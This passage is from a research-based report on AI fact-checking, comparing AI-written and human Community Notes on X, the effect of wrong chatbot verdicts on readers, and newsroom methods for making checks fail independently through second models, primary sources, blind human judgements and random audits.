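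X's public data don't show what raters read before they vote, but the links people include when they write notes give a hint. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok's section of X's site, presumably to its answers, compared with 0.4% of AI notes.

### How AI notes did with raters

Li and Bakker's trial ran from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare their system's 1,614 notes with the 1,332 notes people wrote on the same set of posts. Purnell covered all notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts.

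| | Li and Bakker: AI notes | Li and Bakker: human notes | Purnell: AI notes | Purnell: human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Displayed on the post | 13.1% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Critical ratings that called the note incorrect | 22.7% | 22.9% | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 42.5% | 26.0% | 50.6% | 42.4% |

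(Li and Bakker's critical ratings include "somewhat helpful" ones, so the last two rows are comparable only within each study.)

The display rates conflict. Li and Bakker's system could write notes only on posts that enough users had already flagged, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were older than the AI note. The typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and this lowered the AI notes' scores.

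Purnell's comparison has the opposite problem, because the AI notes were on flagged posts while the human notes could be on any post. About 18% of the human notes argued that a post was *not* misleading, and X never displays those. Excluding them raises the human rate from 8.9% to roughly 11%. AI notes still did better, but part of the remaining gap may come from differences in the posts. When Li and Bakker considered only posts that their system had also chosen, the human rate was 18%.

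The fairest comparison is between ratings by the same person. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which someone had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. People rated the two notes equally in 71.0% of cases, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%. Raters therefore slightly prefer AI notes, and they tend to praise their sources and neutral tone. The preference is strongest among raters in the political middle.

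Neither study checked whether the displayed notes were correct. The closest measure is the "incorrect" tag, which in Purnell's data appears in about 10% of all ratings of AI notes and 11% of those of human notes. But the tag records raters' opinions, so it would miss any error that they also believed.

Li and Bakker also found that AI notes cited sites with better reliability scores from Media Bias/Fact Check than human notes did. But Media Bias/Fact Check covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and a link to a reliable site doesn't show that the page supports the note. A more direct test would be to have fact-checkers research each note in a random sample of displayed notes, without knowing who wrote them.

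Li and Bakker's system had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. Full Fact also caught chatbots making errors most often with fake pictures and videos.

X's own system makes raters' approval harder to interpret, because it filters its drafts by predicted helpfulness before showing them to raters. This probably removes many bad notes, but it could also favour a wrong note that sounds convincing.

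Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, cites a finding that Grok and Perplexity judged 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading to be true. Either the notes or the chatbots were wrong about those posts.

That finding comes from the study of fact-check requests made between February and September 2025, when people wrote nearly all the notes. Grok now drafts many of them, so its answers will probably conflict with the notes less often, even if neither has become more accurate.

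### The errors raters never see

Li and Bakker's outside note writer relied on Grok 4 Fast to search for evidence, although a small model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, used that evidence to decide whether to write a note. The system wrote no note on 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and none on another 6.9% because the evidence was too thin. If Grok's research had wrongly confirmed a false post, that post would have been among the 29.0%, and raters would have had no note to rate.

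Grok's public answers are rarely contradicted either. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, nearly 90% of the posts that Grok had judged accurate received no note at all, and fewer than 2% displayed a note calling them misleading. Grok may have been right about most of the others, but the lack of notes isn't evidence that it was.

### Readers who get a wrong verdict

Readers have the last chance to catch an error. In an early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines, some with ChatGPT's assessment. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. Its assessments didn't make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by people did. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline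 false, people believed the headline less.

Later experiments used better chatbots and found larger effects. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues report a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew which chatbot a check came from, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. The abstract gives no separate result for wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how participants responded when the AI was wrong.

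*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Chatbots* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports on wrong verdicts. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot that could search the web, and then rated it again. One version of the chatbot used left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect left-leaning views, and the other used right-leaning sites and was told to reflect right-leaning views. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and every answer began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

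The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong "False" verdict swayed people about as much as a correct "True". If two chatbots both call a genuine photograph fake, readers will probably not catch the error.

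The wrong "True" verdict on a false headline is the row that matters most for false agreement. On average, it raised people's trust in the headline, but only by a quarter to a half as much as the same verdict did for a true headline. Readers may have found some false headlines hard to believe, or the chatbot's evidence for them may have been weaker.

An "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, so a chatbot that lacks evidence protects readers better by giving that verdict than by guessing. However, the verdict also lowered trust in true headlines in one of the experiments.

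The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version and the kind of headline, so they helped on average. However, He and colleagues found that the chatbots were highly consistent from one conversation to the next. They therefore mostly got the same headlines wrong for everyone who asked, which is why sharing a model is risky.

The experiments have limits as evidence about wrong verdicts. The chatbots made their errors on their own, rather than on randomly chosen headlines, so the headlines they got wrong may differ from the rest. There were also far fewer of them. Participants rated each headline again straight after the conversation, and the change may fade. Nobody saw two chatbots judge the same headline (in the first experiment each person used both versions, but on different headlines), so the results don't show how much more people trust a false claim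 after a second chatbot has confirmed it.

Correct verdicts lowered people's trust in false headlines, and it made little difference whether they thought the chatbot shared their political views. This seems to conflict with the partisan reactions to Grok, but Grok has a famous owner and a public reputation, while participants in He and colleagues' study saw an unfamiliar chatbot and a list of the news outlets it used.

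When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A liberal and a conservative who compared their answers might think they had consulted opposing sources, even though the two versions used the same model with different news sites.

### Whether Grok is replacing Community Notes

People also catch fewer errors if fewer of them are checking. X began letting users tag Grok in early March 2025, and activity on Community Notes fell around the same time. Indicator's article on *@Grok Is This True?* describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before the change to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after, note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found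 a substantial drop in proposed notes, and suggest that people may be using chatbots instead.

They say that their study "does not provide evidence of a causal effect" of Grok on the drop. X gave Grok to everyone at once, so there was no similar group of users without it for comparison. A projection from earlier months can't isolate Grok's effect either, because anything else that changed in March 2025 would look like part of it. The three months before included the inauguration of a new US president, which may have made note-writing unusually busy. Indicator describes Community Notes as in gentle decline anyway.

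Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that get Community Notes. Grok may be handling posts that volunteers would have ignored, or volunteers may leave a post alone once Grok has answered under it.

Wack and Warren looked at the 4,565 posts in their sample that had both a question to Grok and at least one note. The first note came before the first question 45.5% of the time, and the median note came half an hour after the first question. On these posts, contributors and people asking Grok seem to have noticed the same thing at about the same time, and Grok's answer didn't stop contributors from writing notes. Posts where Grok's answer might have stopped them aren't in this group, because those posts have no note.

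AI note writers could also displace human ones. Purnell counted between about 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear fall. (The lowest figure is for March, which the data cover only up to the 23rd.) AI notes rose from 93 in the first month to around 8,000. Purnell concludes that AI was adding to human work, not displacing it. But the count starts six months after Grok began answering users, so it can't show whether Grok had already driven some contributors away. It also ends before X's own system took over much of the work.

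Catching shared errors depends less on the number of checks than on who makes them. If a volunteer who used to look for the original video now asks Grok, X gets another answer from the same model instead of a check against different evidence.

### Whether people absorb the models' errors

People who often consult chatbots might also make the same mistakes on claims they never asked about. Spiro tested this with forecasts, which can eventually be checked against outcomes. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.77, so people who learned from any of them would learn similar mistakes.

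Spiro took 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. If the models had influenced people, the crowd should have moved towards the models' answers.

It did move that way. But models and people both tend to move towards the truth as news comes in, so Spiro separated the two with a regression, a method that estimates the contribution of each influence while holding the other fixed:

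change in the crowd's forecast = constant + a × (outcome − crowd's earlier forecast) + b × (models' forecast − crowd's earlier forecast)

Here *b* measures how strongly the models pulled the crowd towards their forecasts, beyond the shared movement towards the truth. The estimate was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. At that estimate, if the models rated an event 20 points more likely than the crowd did, they would raise the crowd's forecast by about half a point, though anything from a slight fall to a rise of 1.5 points fits the data. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Spiro calculates that about 500 such questions would raise the chance to 80%.

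The conditions also made influence hard to detect. The comparison ends soon after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters would have used it regularly, and the models' forecasts came from versions that didn't exist at the time. Metaculus reports a median, which doesn't change much if only a few people copy a chatbot.

Its forecasters were also far better than the models. Spiro compared them using the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better). The crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. People with that record have little reason to defer to a chatbot, but someone checking a rumour about a distant war may have nothing else to go on.

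Spiro also compared people's and models' errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, they were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 points. After the launch, the similarity disappeared. This may be chance, since the comparison covers only five subjects and 60 questions from after the launch, and Spiro treats the result as suggestive.

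The earlier resemblance can't come from people copying chatbots. Spiro attributes it to the models learning common human mistakes from text that people wrote. If so, an editor and a chatbot can share an error even when the editor has never used a chatbot. An editor who half believes a popular myth and asks a chatbot about it may get a confident yes, and miss the chance to hear from a colleague who would have disagreed.

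## Arranging checks so that they can fail separately

### Deciding which checks must be independent

A newsroom can't make every check independent of every other, and most claims don't need it. Independence is worth the extra work when a wrong verdict would do harm before anyone could correct it, as with a false report that polling stations have closed. It is also worthwhile when nobody else is likely to check the claim, and for claims that chatbots often get wrong together, especially those about new pictures and videos.

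For these claims, the editor picks two checks that must not fail together, usually the reporter's check and the review before publication, because a newsroom can't control what X's note writers or its own readers use. The editor then lists what the two checks share: the wording of the claim, the search, the documents, the model and the person. Changing the model won't fix an error that comes from the documents, so it helps to trace a few past mistakes to their causes before deciding what to change.

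The main argument against adding more checks is cost, though a weak second checker can also make the results worse. For a routine claim backed by a reliable document, one good model and a person who opens the document are often enough.

### Adding a second model

The easiest change is to ask another company's model as well. The evidence that this helps is mixed, and Gorbett and colleagues found that combining model families barely reduced false agreement.

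Pavlíček and colleagues tested several models on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, every model received the same short notes, which mixed the fact-checkers' findings with notes about other claims, so any difference in verdicts had to come from the models. A model could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was not enough. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B got 156 claims right and Google's Gemma 4 31B got 157. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 66. Error consistency, which corrects for accuracy, was 0.78 between these two models but only 0.52 between the 27B Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model.

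A test on legal claims seems to point the other way. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court rulings and asked whether each ruling supported, refuted or didn't mention a claim about it. There were only eight claims, out of 3,396, that all seven models got wrong.

| | Pavlíček and colleagues | Demir and Canbaz |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 300 real claims from published fact-checks | 3,396 claims about rulings, mostly written by an LLM |
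| Evidence | Short notes, some about other claims | The whole ruling |
| Accuracy of the models compared | 52% for both | 81% to 97% |
| Models that all had to fail | 2 | 7 |
| Claims on which they all failed | 124 (42%) | 8 (0.24%) |

The number of models explains part of the gap. Demir and Canbaz don't report results for pairs, but they count how many claims at least three models got wrong, at least four and so on. Those counts imply that an average pair of their models was wrong together on about 3% of claims. Going from two models to seven cuts joint failures from about 3% to 0.24%.

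The difference in task explains the rest of the drop, from 42% to 3%. The answer to each legal claim was in the document supplied, and all but one of the models were right on about 90% of claims or more, so few mistakes could be shared. The fact-checked claims required a judgement about how much evidence is enough. One of them named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The notes confirmed the sentence but not the names. Qwen 27B and Gemma both judged the evidence insufficient, while the fact-checkers had accepted it.

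On at least 87 of the 115 shared mistakes, both models must have answered "not enough information", because Qwen 27B gave a wrong definite verdict on only 28 of the 300 claims. Such answers waste staff time, but they don't put a false claim into print. The settings may have encouraged them, since Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the smaller Qwen model and switched off the models' reasoning.

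Demir and Canbaz's counts only weakly support their suggestion that a majority vote could greatly reduce errors. Four or more of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority vote could be wrong on up to 4.65% of claims, while the best single model was wrong on about 3%. A stricter rule that sends a claim to a person whenever any model dissents would let through at most eight wrong verdicts. Judging by the models' accuracies, it would also send between a fifth and two fifths of all the claims to a person.

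Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this "any objection counts" approach on documents. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces written by Claude, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair (76 errors against 82 on the 29 pieces where every review succeeded), so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more errors, and a cheaper Gemini model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

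Song also ran a small test on 12 articles that PolitiFact had checked, where GPT-5.4 found 77% of the known errors and Claude 56%. At most 16% of any reviewer's objections matched a known error. Some of the others may have been right, but a person has to read them all. In the main experiment, the reviewers from other companies sometimes flagged real tools or features as nonexistent, probably because these weren't in their training data. For the same reason, a second model could reject a true claim about something new.

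An editor should therefore choose the second model by testing it on the newsroom's own recent claims, and should prefer one at least as accurate as the first. Choosing a model that differs from the first in how readily it gives a verdict also helps. When Pavlíček and colleagues let a second procedure overrule a single model, the largest gain, 10 points, came from pairing a model that often declined to decide with one that usually decided. But that pair got 186 claims right, the same number as the smaller Qwen model alone. Asking the smaller model five times, with the notes in a different order each time, raised its score to 196.

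The second model should start in a fresh session without access to the first one's verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposed conclusion from their auditing model because a study had found that models drifted towards an earlier score even when told to ignore it.

### Changing the evidence as well

If two models read the same pages, the second can't reveal what those pages leave out. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, studied this using 15,600 annual reports from US companies. Four open-weight models had to determine whether each report states a numerical debt covenant, a loan condition such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Fixed rules selected passages from the reports, and all four models read the same passages under the same instructions. They all gave the same answer on about 89% of reports.

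Gun then had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the reports in full. Among the reports in which all four models had found no covenant, an estimated 5% contained one. (Counting only the most ordinary kind of covenant lowers this to about 1%.) The sample held 16 of these shared misses, and Gun traced every one to a rule that applied to all four models:

- In eight, the instructions didn't ask for that kind of clause.
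- In five, the rules for picking passages had left the clause out.
- Two covenants were formulas, which the software didn't count as numbers.
- One covenant ran across a page break. All four models found it, but the software discarded their answers because it couldn't match the quotations to the text.

More models would have made little difference. When Gun changed one rule to also count loan agreements attached to a report, the share of reports in which each model found a covenant rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, from between 20% and 22%, while disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Two more models that Gun later ran on the same passages showed the same pattern.

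A newsroom that sends one summary of a claim and one set of search results to three chatbots has built a similar pipeline. The second check should start from the original post or broadcast and run its own search. For a high-risk claim, it should also go to a primary source: a recording for a quotation, the company's filing for an appointment, the official table for a statistic, and, for a picture, the person who took it or someone at the place it shows. In tests with hand-picked evidence, better documents also made the models more accurate.

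Readers sometimes check a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, as some participants did in the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026). Participants named agreement between sources as their main reason for accepting an answer.

Primary sources take longer to consult than a chatbot, and they can also be wrong. A press office may deny a true story, or a witness may misremember. But these errors are unlikely to match a chatbot's unless the witness has read the same rumour the chatbot repeats.

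### Recording a person's view first

A person who reads the model's verdict before looking at the claim is a weaker second check. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on online shopping, an AI summary influenced people's opinions of a product more when they read it before the customer reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order.

Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's seems to help, but not reliably. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that people diagnosing medical images relied less on wrong AI advice if they had recorded a provisional diagnosis first. But the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had also recorded their own assessments first, and they still moved towards the AI's, whether or not this improved them. Time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier research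 that found experts who decide first make less use of correct advice, and one comparison that found no difference in accuracy.

A stricter arrangement hides the model's verdict from people. A person and an AI judge the case separately, the verdict stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated this in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), using more than 41,000 judgements from 10 existing datasets, including ones on deepfake videos and news headlines. In all 10, the arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases.

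Separate judging did better overall, but when the AI was wrong, which is the case that matters most here, it did about 12 points worse than people who saw the advice. People and the AI tended to go wrong on the same cases, so the second person rejected a wrong AI verdict only 47% of the time. The overall gain came from the 77% of cases where the AI was right, on which separate judging did about 10 points better. At these averages, the advantage would vanish if the AI were right on only about 53% of claims, which is conceivable for new pictures and breaking news. The rule also accepts any mistake that the first person and the AI share, because nobody looks at the case again.

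Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, make the best case against asking people first. In their online experiment, participants judged whether statements were true, with or without GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. The most accurate policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain statements along with the AI's estimate. Collecting people's own views first would have improved accuracy negligibly. Participants gave the AI too little weight because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

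That result is about average accuracy on a research database of statements with known answers. An average gives no extra weight to a mistake that every checker shares, and under this policy nobody looks at the AI's confident errors. The policy makes sense for a newsroom that mainly wants to get through routine claims. If a shared mistake about a claim would do serious harm, a person should write down a verdict and its main source before seeing any model's answer.

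What the person sees afterwards also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people recruited online check sentences from Gemini's answers with the help of an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, people were right 69.3% of the time working alone and 73.3% of the time when they also saw the AI's search results and the passages it selected. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people do worse than unaided when it was wrong. After the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict, made them less accurate. So an editor should show staff the links and quotations first and keep the verdict hidden.

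### Letting a checker decline

Every checker, including the person, should be able to abstain. A newsroom can test whether a model abstains by giving it pages unrelated to the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with all 300 of their claims, and the small Qwen model still gave a definite verdict on 43 and the larger one on 21. Many of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models had learned the answers in training.

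Others came from a misreading. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated notes mentioned a prank website called React 365. Several copies of the small model cross-examined the evidence, and this procedure ruled the claim refuted on the grounds that it came from a prank website. The quotation was genuine, so checking that the quoted words exist would not have caught the error.

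Demir and Canbaz found a similar weakness. Their models wrongly marked as supported 15.4% of the claims that a ruling didn't mention, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. Some of the unmentioned claims were true as general law.

A model that is allowed to abstain may do so too often. Qwen 27B answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, and 113 of those answers were wrong. If a newsroom's model declines half of what it is given, staff will stop reading the refusals or stop using the model. An editor can adjust the wording of the instructions until the model declines rarely enough to be useful, and then repeat the test with unrelated pages.

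Asking an AI the same question many times gives another signal of which answers people should check. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and sent the sentence to people when no more than 62% of the usable answers agreed. The AI alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. Having people check the 280 doubtful sentences raised this to 89.3%, or 91.3% when they could see the AI's evidence. But roughly 125 of the AI's approximately 236 errors were on sentences where more than 62% of the answers agreed, so no person would have seen them.

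### Auditing the verdicts that agree

Claims go to a person automatically when the models disagree or abstain, but not when they agree, so somebody has to check a random sample of the agreed claims from scratch. A newsroom that used Gun's four models and reviewed only their disagreements would have accepted 89% of the reports without human review.

A newsroom can find no errors in a sample of agreed verdicts even when some of the others are wrong. If 5% of agreed verdicts are wrong, the chance that 60 random ones contain no error is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. So after an error-free sample of 60, an error rate much above 5% is unlikely, but one just under 5% is still possible. For an error-free sample of 300, the limit is about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same limits.

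| Agreed verdicts audited at random | Highest plausible error rate if none is wrong | Highest plausible error rate if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

(The table uses 95% confidence, so the true rate would exceed the limit at most one time in 20.)

The sample of verdicts to audit has to be random. Picking the ones that look odd will catch more mistakes, but it gives no estimate of how many remain. The auditor should work from the original claim without seeing the verdict or the pages it was based on, or the audit will repeat any error in them.

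Errors in "true" and "false" verdicts need separate counts, because their rates can differ a lot. When all four of Gun's models found a covenant, the full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 reports. When all four found none, 16 of the 220 sampled reports still contained one. A newsroom that audits one type of verdict more heavily has to weight the results before combining them.

Auditors share errors too. Gun's two full readers were both LLMs, and they agreed on 410 of 420 reports. If both overlooked the same covenant, the 5% estimate is too low.

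The objection to auditing is that it takes time. At 20 minutes each, 300 audits take 100 hours, so most newsrooms will have to build up their samples over several weeks. They should restart the count whenever the model, the instructions or the search tool changes.

### Keeping a record of every verdict

A newsroom that discovers one wrong verdict needs to find the others with the same cause. Besides the claim, date, model and verdict that an accuracy test already needs, staff should save:

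- the original post or message that contained the claim
- the instructions given to the model
- copies of the pages the model opened, not just links
- any run that failed
- the person who reviewed the verdict, and what the newsroom published

If a bad page caused the error, staff search the record for every verdict that relied on that page or a copy of it. If the model caused it, they pull out similar claims it judged in the same period.

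Pavlíček and colleagues stored a digital fingerprint of each model and its instructions, and their software would not run if either had changed. This works for models on the newsroom's own computers, but users of a hosted chatbot may be able to record only the name shown on the screen.

Song's experiment ran into this and other problems. The records listed the model Song had requested, but not the version that the companies' servers ran. In 14 sessions the review crashed or produced unreadable output, and the original scoring counted these as reviews that found no errors. A newsroom could easily make the same mistake, and treating a failed check as a clean one is worse than not checking. Song also excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word inside the program that wrote the files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them.

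The record will contain unproven accusations against real people, so the newsroom should limit who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

### What platforms would have to disclose

Outsiders can't do the same tracing for checks on a platform. To make it possible for AI-written Community Notes, X would have to publish the model and version that drafted each note, any model that filtered it, and the pages those models opened. X already publishes code and monthly totals for its own AI note writer, so it must have much of this information.

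Disclosure is harder for posts with no note. X would have to show whether no AI examined the post, an AI judged it accurate, an AI lacked the evidence to judge it, or the run failed. It would also need people to check a random sample of the posts its AI let through, for the same reason that a newsroom audits agreed verdicts.

If X published this for each post, readers would probably take "examined, no note" as an endorsement, and people who spread falsehoods would learn which ones get past the checks. X could instead publish totals and give researchers the post-level data.

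Chatbot companies would need to attach a dated version label to each answer and list every page the model opened. Meta and TikTok would first have to state whether their notes involve a model. A label that only lets outsiders see whether two verdicts came from the same model would reveal little about how it works, though the companies may object that details of their models are commercially sensitive.

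### A week with 200 claims

Suppose a newsroom has 200 claims to check in a week. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, and the staff times are the least certain. The online participants in Jain and colleagues' study rated 13 to 25 sentences an hour. A journalist who has to find and read a source will be slower, so the example allows 20 minutes for a routine claim and 45 for a high-risk one.

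On Monday the editor marks 40 claims as high-risk, mostly pictures, accusations and claims about voting. A journalist checks each one against primary sources and writes down a verdict before reading a model's answer. The journalist and the model disagree on 10, and a second journalist settles those without seeing either verdict.

The other 160 claims go to two models from different companies, each running its own search. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of them and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their verdicts conflict on about 20 claims, and both are wrong on about six. On another 20, at least one model gives no verdict. Staff settle these 40 claims by hand and audit a random 30 of the roughly 120 on which the models agree.

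On Thursday the audit finds a wrong vote count from a council meeting. Both models had used copies of the same agency story. The record lists four more verdicts based on that story, and staff recheck them.

| Task | Claims | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check high-risk claims against primary sources | 40 | 45 | 30.0 |
| Settle disagreements on high-risk claims | 10 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Run two models on routine claims and save the record | 160 | 2 | 5.3 |
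| Settle contradictions and abstentions | 40 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Audit agreed verdicts | 30 | 20 | 10.0 |
| Recheck verdicts that share a bad source | 4 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Total | | | 65.0 |

Staff spend 30 of the 65 hours on the routine claims, compared with 53 if they checked all 160 by hand. On average the audit finds one or two of the six shared mistakes, and about one week in six it finds none, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many get through. The audit sample reaches 60 claims in two weeks and 300 in ten.

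About 16 of the 160 routine verdicts would be wrong with one model, compared with six with two. If staff settle the contradictions correctly, the second model prevents about 10 mistakes and adds roughly nine hours of work. If the correlation were 0.68, as it was between copies of one model in the forecasting study, the second model would prevent only about five.

The number of claims that staff need to settle is the estimate most likely to be wrong. Grok and Perplexity agreed on about 58% of posts from X when unsettled posts were included. If the newsroom's models agreed at the same rate, staff would have to settle about 67 routine claims instead of 40, which would add nine hours.

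A newsroom with one fact-checker could follow the same plan for about half as many claims. At 15 audits a week, it would need four weeks to reach a sample of 60.
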